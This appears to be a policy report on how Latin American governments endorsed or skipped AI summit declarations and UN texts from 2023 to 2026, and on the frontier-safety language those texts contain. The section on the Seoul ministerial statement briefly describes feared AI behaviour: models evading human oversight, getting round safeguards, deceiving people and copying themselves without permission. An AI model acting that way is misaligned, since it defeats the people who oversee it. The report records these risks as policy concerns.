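# Latin American governments on AI at the international summits and the United Nations, 2023–2026

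## The summits, the UN bodies and the words at issue

Since 2023, Latin American governments have endorsed declarations at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), negotiated and voted on AI at the United Nations, and campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Brazil chaired the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2024 and BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, in 2025. Both groups issued texts on AI while Brazil was chair.

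At the first AI summit, in November 2023, Brazil and Chile joined 26 other countries and the European Union in warning that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Latin American governments differed in whether they later repeated the warning, objected to it, replaced it with another concern or dropped it. Some changed course when a new president took office, so most claims about "Latin America" need to specify a country and a date.

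In this report, Latin America means the nineteen Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking states of the Americas: Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador, Nicaragua, Costa Rica, Panama, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Chile, Argentina, Paraguay, Uruguay and Brazil. Many lists add Haiti, which belongs to the Caribbean Community, a bloc of mostly English-speaking states. The report covers Haiti and the other Caribbean states where they acted jointly with their Latin American neighbours.

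### The forums and who gets in

| Forum | Date and place | Who endorsed or takes part | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | November 2023, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024, South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Leaders' declaration and ministerial statement |
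| G20 summit | November 2024, Rio de Janeiro | G20 members, with Brazil in the chair | Leaders' declaration, by consensus |
| AI Action Summit | February 2025, Paris | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Statement |
| BRICS summit | July 2025, Rio de Janeiro | BRICS members, with Brazil in the chair | Leaders' declaration, by consensus |
| AI Impact Summit | February 2026, New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Declaration |
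| UN General Assembly | Yearly sessions, New York | All 193 UN member states | Resolutions, by consensus or by vote |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Regular meetings, Geneva | 128 states that have joined the convention | Decisions by consensus; protocols that bind the states accepting them |

The AI summits have no charter and no fixed membership. A government volunteers to host and invites the others. The UK convened the first, and before it ended South Korea and France had agreed to host the next ones, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). In January 2026 the Swiss government offered to host the 2027 summit in Geneva and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). By August it had chosen a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust",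 and two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy and safe use. The Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced these months before the summit. The host chooses the subject, and the guests negotiate within it. No Latin American government has hosted one of these summits.

Hosts have also held smaller meetings within the summits. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration, published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of the ten is a Latin American state. A government missing from a list of names may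 only have been absent from the meeting. The Bletchley list, for example, names the countries present, so Mexico's absence from it is no evidence that Mexico disagreed.

The G20 and BRICS, by contrast, have fixed members, and the chair rotates among them. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico belong to the G20, and Brazil is the only Latin American country with full membership of BRICS. The chair sets the programme and circulates drafts, but the other members must accept the final wording.

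Every Latin American government has a seat at the UN by right. Most developing countries negotiate there through a bloc, the Group of 77 and China (G77 and China), but Mexico left it in 1994 and negotiates on its own. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed states to creating an expert panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 and who are to write one summary report a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other participants together for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

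The Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies' remits. Governments that want rules for autonomous weapons therefore pursue them in the Assembly's disarmament committee or under the CCW, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate injury. An expert group under the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade.

### What each kind of text binds a state to

A state that endorses an AI summit declaration takes on no legal duty, so a government that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and then did nothing about frontier models broke no rule. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations and not taking on obligations. The 1984 Joint Declaration in which the United Kingdom and China agreed on the future of Hong Kong, however, is a treaty. Fortune (2026)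 described the New Delhi AI summit text, which both the United States and China endorsed, as a "nonbinding agreement". States do not sign and ratify non-binding declarations, according to Canada's Department of Justice, although officials and journalists speak of "signatories". The department adds that such declarations may still carry political or moral force.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states either. The UN Charter gives the Assembly the power to make recommendations, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains, though the Assembly can create UN bodies and appoint people to them. It adopts about 80% of its resolutions by consensus, which means that no state asked for a vote. A government that dislikes a paragraph may still let the text through, and it can put its reservations on record by explaining its position in the meeting. According to the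 United Nations' *Action Phase*, a delegation with "even considerable objections" may join a consensus when it would find it hard to vote in favour. A consensus resolution is therefore poor evidence of what any one government thinks, and explanations of position, where they exist, are better evidence.

Any one state can force a vote, and in a recorded vote the UN publishes how each state voted. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The two votes against came from the United States and Paraguay. If nobody had asked for a vote, there might be no record of Paraguay's opposition. A vote gives a resolution no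 extra legal force, but outsiders can learn more from it about governments' positions.

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal rights and duties between the states that join it. Diplomats who want rules on autonomous weapons usually ask for a "legally binding instrument", which can mean either a new treaty or a protocol added to an existing one. Such a protocol could be added to the CCW, a framework treaty to which states have already attached protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

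The parties to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons decide by consensus, so a single state can stop a negotiation from starting. In November 2026 the 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status. The Associated Press found no firm commitment in the outcome (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

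A majority in the General Assembly can outvote objectors and call a conference to write a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the main military powers may stay out.

### Frontier AI, inequality and the four marks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, whereas an older system might only recognise faces or score loan applications. The Bletchley participants defined the frontier as models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", and they also included narrower systems with similarly dangerous capabilities. Because the definition moves with the technology, a model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it in December 2026, and a government that accepted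 the term in 2023 accepted a concern with models that did not yet exist.

A simple test helps to tell whether an official text deals with the dangers of such models in particular or with AI in general. It looks for four marks:

1. The text mentions highly capable general-purpose models.
2. It mentions severe or catastrophic harm.
3. It mentions loss of control or misalignment, that is, an AI system that escapes human direction or pursues aims its makers did not intend.
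4. It mentions testing or risk thresholds for such models. A threshold is a level of danger at which developers or governments must act.

Wording counts as frontier-safety language if it has at least one of the four marks. This invented sentence has three: "Developers should test their most powerful general-purpose models before release to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon." It mentions general-purpose models, a severe harm and testing. It does not mention loss of control, because the danger is a person misusing a model that works as intended.

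Applying the test takes some judgement. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a stock phrase in UN resolutions, does not count, because it can describe a hospital's booking software as well as a frontier model. A call for human oversight does not count by itself, because officials also oversee ordinary systems. The same is true of "meaningful human control" in debates on autonomous weapons, where the phrase usually refers to a commander's responsibility for an attack. A warning that a system might escape human control would count, whether in those debates or elsewhere.

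The test is also biased toward vocabulary that took shape mainly among AI companies, researchers and governments in the United States and Britain. A ministry in Bogotá or Montevideo might share the worry but express it in the language of human rights or sovereignty. A text without marks is therefore evidence that a government left the subject out, but showing that it rejected the subject requires an objection, a vote, or a draft from which its negotiators removed the words.

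The inequality framing treats unequal access to AI, and AI's unequal effects within and between countries, as the main problem to solve. The Assembly's 2025 resolution is a typical example. It gives the Global Dialogue the aim of closing "the digital divides between and within countries" and lists computing power and skills in developing countries among its topics. This framing can appear in the same document as frontier-safety language. The Bletchley Declaration includes a passage on the digital divide, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement covers both severe risks and unequal access. A text's concern with inequality therefore does not count as a refusal of frontier safety. The test is whether the marks of frontier-safety language also appear, and how much of the text each subject takes up.

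### How much weight the evidence bears

The record consists of seven kinds of evidence, and they differ in what it cost a government to produce them.

- A signature on a summit declaration is cheap. Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the New Delhi text after the summit had closed, according to Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026).
- A text that a government drafted as chair shows its priorities, because it chose the topics and much of the first wording. The final version also contains what other members insisted on.
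- A speech is a government's own wording, free of compromise, but it commits nobody and the speaker shapes it for the audience in the room.
- A negotiating position shows what a government wanted before the bargaining. It can be hard to pin on one state: when Uruguay's delegate spoke for the G77 and China in February 2026, she was giving the bloc's view.
- A recorded vote forces a public choice, though the motive may lie off the main question. Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel and abstained because it objected to one Russian expert.
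- A written submission to the UN sets out a national position at some length. Small foreign ministries often send none, so silence means little.
- A law, an institution or a budget costs money and political effort. A government that sets up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, has to hire people and keep paying them after the summit is over.

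## Signatures at Bletchley and Seoul

Brazil and Chile endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and Chile and Mexico endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May 2024. Both texts came from AI summits and dealt with frontier AI at length. The other sixteen Latin American states are not listed as endorsing either.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the four marks

The Bletchley Declaration has ten paragraphs in the version the UK government published. The first three discuss AI in general, including its use in housing, education and the courts, its promise for health and food security, and the need to protect rights and privacy. The word "frontier" first appears in the fourth paragraph and recurs in five of the remaining six. All four marks are present, though some are weaker than others.

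The governments saw "particular safety risks" in highly capable general-purpose models, including foundation models, which developers train once on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many uses.

The Bletchley signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the disinformation that these systems might amplify. They did not describe a catastrophe or estimate its likelihood, and they did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

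The participants wrote in the Bletchley Declaration that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the models' behaviour hard to predict. They gave no example of a failure of control, so a minister new to the debate could have read the phrase as a remark about software quality.

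The fourth mark covers testing or risk thresholds, and the Bletchley text includes only testing. The governments assigned the developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing and evaluating their models. The governments themselves planned to work on evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise. They set no level of danger at which anyone would have to act. The signatories wanted developers to test their models but did not ask them to hand a model to anyone. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore overstates the declaration when it says that it called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. The plan for governments to test models came a day later, from the smaller group, which included no Latin American state.

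The Bletchley Declaration is cautiously worded. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times, counting "context-appropriate", and usually qualifies something a government or company might otherwise have had to do. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They accepted that national approaches would differ and that a country might classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Brazil's Congress and Chile's ministries could therefore go on writing AI rules as they chose.

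### Development and the digital divide

The Bletchley Declaration addressed concerns that a government with no frontier developers and little interest in misalignment could share. Its signatories hoped to use AI for public services, food security, clean energy, biodiversity and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which set targets for 2030 on poverty, health and the environment. Before discussing frontier AI, they listed fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues to address, and called all of them "critically important".

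The sentence closest to the inequality framing is in the sixth paragraph, where the governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. No state promised money, computing power or access to models. The text has only this one sentence on the subject, compared with several paragraphs on frontier risk.

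The discussion at the summit seems to have been broader than the declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes disagreement among participants about which risks should come first, with some suggesting that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality might be an urgent threat. Participants also discussed developing countries, which may lack the chips, data and software to build AI but will still feel its effects. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme on AI for development across Africa.

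The chair did not attribute any of these remarks to a country, so the summary does not show whether Brazil or Chile made them. Participants also mentioned the "recently agreed Santiago Declaration", a Latin American and Caribbean text on ethical AI. Chile had led it, and 20 countries of the region had met at the presidential palace in Santiago to seek a common voice on AI regulation, according to *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the Chilean investment agency InvestChile published a week before Bletchley.

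These passages made the declaration easy for a developing country to accept. It is unclear whether Brazil and Chile accepted it because of them, since neither government seems to have explained its decision.

### Who went, and what they said afterwards

The British organisers wanted a small meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, expected about 100 attendees and far fewer invitations than for a UN climate conference. About 150 people attended. The UK government (2023) described the declaration as an agreement among "leading AI nations", a label that flattered any government included.

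The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), last updated the day before the meeting, lists Brazil among the confirmed governments but not Chile, which endorsed the declaration. New Zealand is on the list but did not endorse the declaration until October 2024. Apart from the British hosts and the EU, Chile and New Zealand are the only differences between the governments expected and those that endorsed. Chile may have confirmed late. The declaration includes it among the "countries represented", and the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores de Chile's *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a foreign ministry paper written after the 2025 Paris summit, includes Bletchley among the summits in which the country took part. The only other Latin American name on the British list is an Argentine university, the National University of Córdoba.

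The organisers named the governments and institutions but not the people who spoke for them. Neither Brazil nor Chile appears to have published its delegate's name or a statement on leaving the summit. The closest evidence of what officials thought of the summit comes from documents written for other purposes.

In Brazil, the governance group for the national AI strategy met on 5 December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley. More than fifty people attended from ministries, industry, universities and civil society, including one from the foreign ministry. According to the minutes, *8ª Reunião do Grupo de Governança da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2023), published by the science ministry (MCTI), acting secretary Henrique Miguel stressed the growing foreign demand to know Brazil's position on AI. The group then discussed statistics, research funding, a planned AI observatory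 and the use of AI in government. An official summarising the debate on regulation described agreement on the need for ethical use but disagreement over what to regulate and how, given the wish to keep the country competitive. The minutes mention neither Bletchley nor frontier models. This is thin evidence, because the group's business was domestic and the minutes are a summary, but the meeting was a natural place for the science ministry to mention any new work arising from Bletchley.

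Chile has left a fuller record. A decree dated 11 April 2024, less than six weeks before the Seoul summit, approved an updated national AI policy (Diario Oficial, *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"*, 2025). In a new section on international coordination in the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Gobierno de Chile, 2024), the government complained that emerging countries, and Latin America and the Caribbean in particular, had taken little part in writing the principles that would govern AI. It argued that the discussion, like most of the technology, had been concentrated in the Global North. It credited only one international text, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with recognising the problem. The section has none of the four marks and does not mention Bletchley, whose declaration Chile had endorsed five months earlier.

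The order of events partly explains this. Between June and September 2023, before Bletchley, more than 300 people debated AI policy using a UNESCO questionnaire that measures how ready a country is to apply AI ethically. In early 2024 another 640 answered an online consultation on governance and ethics. The policy was organised around ethics before Chilean officials had to consider a text on frontier models.

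The policy also suggests a motive for endorsing. In it, the government aimed to take part in international forums on AI and form alliances with the leading AI countries. A state with those aims may care more about being a signatory than about what the text says. The foreign ministry's later paper fits that reading. The ministry wrote that Chile had promoted the "ethical and responsible" development of AI, and that its participation in the British, Korean and French summits reflected this. It did not mention frontier safety there, although that was the reason the British had called the first summit.

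### Two texts at Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 21 May 2024, leaders met online and issued the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. Ten countries and the EU endorsed both, none of them in Latin America. Ministers met in person on the second day, when Chile and Mexico were among the 27 countries that, along with the EU, endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

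One might expect the smaller club to have produced the tougher text. On frontier risks it was the other way round.

| Mark | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable general-purpose models | Yes, with a definition | Yes, in a reference to developers of frontier AI | Yes, throughout the section on safety |
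| Severe or catastrophic harm | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic" | No | Yes: "severe risks", with chemical and biological weapons as an example |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes, in general terms | No | Yes, with specific behaviours |
| Testing or thresholds for such models | Testing only | Testing of AI in general, in the annex | Both |
| Latin American endorsers | Brazil, Chile | None | Chile, Mexico |

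The leaders' text, as published by the Australian government, is mostly about keeping safety, innovation and inclusivity together. Its strongest link to frontier safety is indirect, through its mention of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 companies at the summit to publish how they would measure the risks of their models. The ministers' statement includes frontier-safety details in its own text, so Chile and Mexico signed more explicit language on the subject than the ten leaders did that week.

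### Severe risks and thresholds

The ministers described two kinds of severe risk: that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight. On oversight, the Seoul text is far more concrete than the Bletchley phrase about control. It mentions models that get round their safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without a human's permission. It also covers a model's "propensity" to do these things as well as its capability, a distinction that matters in safety testing because a model that can deceive its users may rarely do so. The ministers acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment" and called for more empirical data on models that can act on their own.

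The statement defines a threshold as the point at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate precautions. The first step in finding it is to choose a dangerous capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon. Testers then measure how much of that capability a model has, taking into account how people would really use it. The next step is to judge how bad the consequences could be without safeguards. If they could be severe, the developer needs protections strong enough to reduce the risk. The ministers proposed that assessments could also consider a model's limitations, its resistance to attack, the larger system it is part of and the number of people it reaches.

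They did not set any thresholds, but planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in France. The UK government presented this more boldly. In its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued the same day, countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised that they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Chile and Mexico had endorsed a plan to make proposals but had not committed to a particular limit on AI development.

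Most of the work in the plan would have fallen to others. The ministers recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but Chile and Mexico had no companies building such models. The passage on AI safety institutes also refers each time to "other relevant institutions", and the plans to share testing data apply "as appropriate", so a country without an institute could endorse the section without changing what it was doing.

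The rest of the statement offered more to a middle-income country. In separate sections on innovation and inclusivity, the ministers supported easier access to AI resources for small firms and universities, joint research with developing countries, and efforts to bridge divides "between and within countries". The Bletchley declaration had only one sentence on the digital divide. The ministers also wanted testing methods to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which has some practical importance for Spanish speakers because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. They still put safety first and gave it the longest section.

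### Endorsing from a distance

Chile and Mexico may not have sent anyone to Seoul. No Latin American government appears on the official list of participants in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the organisers updated three weeks after the event. Eight of the 27 endorsing countries are missing from the list, including Kenya, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

Two other accounts agree. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments, the European Commission and the UN as the main participants in the ministers' sessions, then gives a longer list of those that adopted the statement. *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*, a Korean news report in Asia Business Daily, put the number of delegations at 21, the same total. The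 Japanese list covers only "main" participants, and Chile's foreign ministry later wrote that the country had taken part in the Korean summit, so a junior diplomat may have attended or an official may have followed from elsewhere. Based on the available lists, though, Chile and Mexico most likely agreed to the text without a minister present.

The text is written in the name of the "ministers" of 27 countries and based on a discussion that some of them probably did not attend, which affects how much their endorsement reveals. Officials in Santiago and Mexico City could have commented on drafts before the meeting, but there is no public record of this.

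### Brazil's absence from the Seoul text

Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul texts. It is also missing from both lists of participants. There is no known public explanation from the Brazilian government or from the Korean or British hosts.

It is also uncertain whether Brazil was invited to Seoul. According to CSIS, the summit used the same invitation list as Bletchley, which would include Brazil. But Mexico endorsed the Seoul statement without having been at Bletchley, so the lists must have differed unless Mexico had declined the first invitation. CSIS also wrote that the leaders' session brought together the same governments as the first summit, but only ten countries and the EU issued the session's declaration. CSIS was probably describing the hosts' arrangements loosely, and its account is weak evidence that Brazil was invited.

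Two other countries, China and Ireland, endorsed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. The UK government confirmed that Chinese officials attended the Seoul talks in person and joined the discussion of AI safety, so China at least made a choice not to sign, even if it gave no reasons. Brazil, judging by the lists, did not attend. Its missing signature could reflect an objection to the wording about thresholds, but also a clash of dates, a short-staffed ministry or an invitation that never arrived.

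No evidence shows that Brazil is missing from the Seoul signatories because it rejected frontier safety. That remains possible, since the Seoul text went further than the Bletchley declaration, which Brazil had signed.

### What a name on an invitation-only list can show

Brazil endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement. Mexico did the opposite, endorsing the more explicit Seoul text six months after Bletchley. Since Mexico's absence from the first list does not seem to have reflected hostility, Brazil's absence from the second is not enough to show it.

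The absence of sixteen states from both lists is harder still to interpret. The hosts probably never invited most of them. New Zealand's late endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration shows that a government could join after the event, but New Zealand had been on the list of expected guests. Colombia or Uruguay would have had to ask to join a text that others had written, for no obvious gain.

A signature shows only that some part of a government was willing to be associated with the wording, but ministries do sometimes refuse. The evidence is strongest for Chile, which endorsed frontier-safety language twice in seven months and accepted a much more specific version the second time. Mexico and Brazil each endorsed such language once. None of the three is known to have proposed any of the language on catastrophic harm, control or thresholds, and the Chilean government's own documents from the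 same period are about ethics and the region's exclusion from rule-making.

The signatures are most useful as a starting point for comparison. In November 2023 Brazil endorsed a text with all four marks, so when a later text drafted under Brazil's chairmanship lacks them, officials' unfamiliarity with the ideas cannot fully explain the omission.

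## Signatures at Paris and New Delhi

Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay endorsed the statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. A year later, ten Latin American states endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Neither text has any of the four marks of frontier-safety language, although Brazil, Chile and Mexico had each accepted such language at Bletchley or Seoul. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the launch of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which has all four marks. No Latin American government is among its first nine signatories.

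### What the Paris participants put first

Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people attended, far more than at Bletchley. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli, attributes the change of subject to the French government, which replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name and used "action" mostly to mean the adoption of AI. France used the event to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

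The French presidency, known as the Élysée, published the outcome on the second day. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs. In the third, the participants affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
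- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

The participants attached some action to three of these. Nine governments launched a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI. The participants welcomed an International Energy Agency observatory on AI's energy use, which was due to open that April, according to Climate Action. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

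Inequality is a theme throughout the text. The participants presented their work as a way to bridge digital divides and stressed "the need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" and to help developing countries build AI capacity.

The Paris statement covers safety in one paragraph, the fifth, which is three sentences long. The participants said that the benefits of AI depend on progress on "Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, meaning false and misleading content, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement.

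The statement has none of the four marks. The participants favoured "open AI models" but did not single out the most capable ones. They named no severe harm and did not mention loss of control or misalignment. "Audit" appears in a list of subjects for the public-interest platform, between openness and computing power, with no link to dangerous capabilities. The statement comes closest to a mark when it refers, without describing them, to the commitments on frontier models that companies had made at Seoul.

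The omission of thresholds is the most telling because ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on risk thresholds to the French summit, a plan that Chile and Mexico had endorsed. In Paris, both countries endorsed a statement that contained no such proposals and did not mention the plan. Officials also had material to draw on. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the first International AI Safety Report shortly before the summit, and according to CSIS some side events concentrated on loss of human control, but the statement included none of this.

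A footnote restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This restriction does not explain the missing marks, because people can misuse civil technology too, and the Seoul ministers had written at length about that danger.

The participants were more definite about the UN, reaffirming their commitment to start the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly had not yet set up. This commitment may have mattered more to Uruguay or Brazil than the safety paragraph did, since no host controls the invitations at the UN.

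### Two refusals with different reasons

The United States and the United Kingdom attended but did not sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, reporting for Reuters, wrote that a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer initially said Britain would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national interest". According to CSIS, a spokesperson later told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security".

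The second British reason, that the drafters left out national security, overlaps only partly with frontier safety. A government worried about national security has reason to care whether a model can help people launch cyberattacks or build weapons. But days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that its own interest was narrowing. Its refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that it wanted all four marks back in the text.

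The United States gave no official reason for not signing the Paris statement, according to Agence Europe. CSIS reports that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against hasty regulation.

A government that found the statement too weak on danger would therefore not have been alone in declining it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publicly asked countries not to sign. The four Latin American governments signed anyway, accepting an omission that the UK had treated as a reason to refuse. This does not show that they wanted the omission, as they may have valued the text for what it said about access and the UN.

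### Who endorsed in Paris

Published accounts disagree about which Latin American states were endorsers. The longest list has ten or more, but the correct number is four.

The Élysée's first list, from 11 February, has 73 numbered entries. It mixes governments with organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face, repeats Estonia and omits Cambodia. The Latin American governments on it are Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay. It also includes the Latin American Association on Internet, an industry group.

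The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) is the French government's fuller version. It leaves out most of the organisations on the first list, adds Cambodia, and has 60 entries, 58 of them states. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 60 entries. Both versions include the same four Latin American states as the first list, and neither includes Colombia or Peru.

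Some outside counts are higher. Climate Action lists 61 countries plus the two unions, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. The Élysée had told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so a few may have signed late.

TEDIC's *AI Action Summit*, an account by a Paraguayan digital-rights organisation whose director attended, includes Colombia and Peru among the signatories. Colombia may well have signed late. Peru's signature is more doubtful, because TEDIC could easily have confused the summit's civil statement with a separate Paris declaration from the same week. In April 2025 the Peruvian government told the UN, in *Opinión de la República del Perú sobre la inteligencia artificial*, that it had taken part at a high level in the summit's "Military Talks" and had joined a Paris declaration on keeping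 human control over AI-based weapons. The submission dealt only with military AI, though, so Peru had no occasion to mention the civil statement even if it had signed it.

TEDIC also wrote that Argentina, Barbados, Guatemala, Haiti, Jamaica and Panama signed a day after the others, but none of the six is on the French or Canadian lists. This is probably a misreading. The statement's first paragraph refers to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a separate agreement on development and climate with its own members, and TEDIC may have mistaken a note of those members for a list of late signatories.

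Without those names, the Paris summit changed little in the region's record. Brazil, Chile and Mexico had already endorsed a summit text in 2023 or 2024, and Uruguay was the only clear newcomer. Costa Rica attended, according to TEDIC, but is not on the lists.

Besides signing, Chile was the only Latin American country among the nine founders of the public-interest platform. The others were Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The founders planned to support shared data, open models, auditing, computing power and training. Chile's role as a founder is better evidence of the government's priorities than its signature, because founders can expect requests for staff and money. The platform also fits the complaint in Chile's 2024 AI policy that the region had little part in writing the rules or building the technology. The statement includes no sums for individual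 founders, so the size of Chile's commitment is unclear.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series hosted by a developing country. The Indian organisers arranged it around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, access, science and energy efficiency. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with its list of endorsers.

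Ten of the 90 countries that endorsed are Latin American: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru. Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago also endorsed. Nine Latin American states did not: Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama, Uruguay and Venezuela.

Uruguay is the only Latin American state that is on the Paris lists but not the New Delhi one. Argentina is the only G20 country that endorsed none of the texts from the four summits. Russia and the United States, which did not endorse the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Saudi Arabia. The list does not show whether Argentina refused the text or never answered the invitation. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined late, so a scheduling conflict in February does not fully explain the absence of either Uruguay or Argentina.

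In the two-paragraph section "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers described secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a foundation for trust and economic benefit. They noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that allow innovation while serving the public interest. The second paragraph is about two voluntary resources, a guidance note and the Trusted AI Commons, which is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt.

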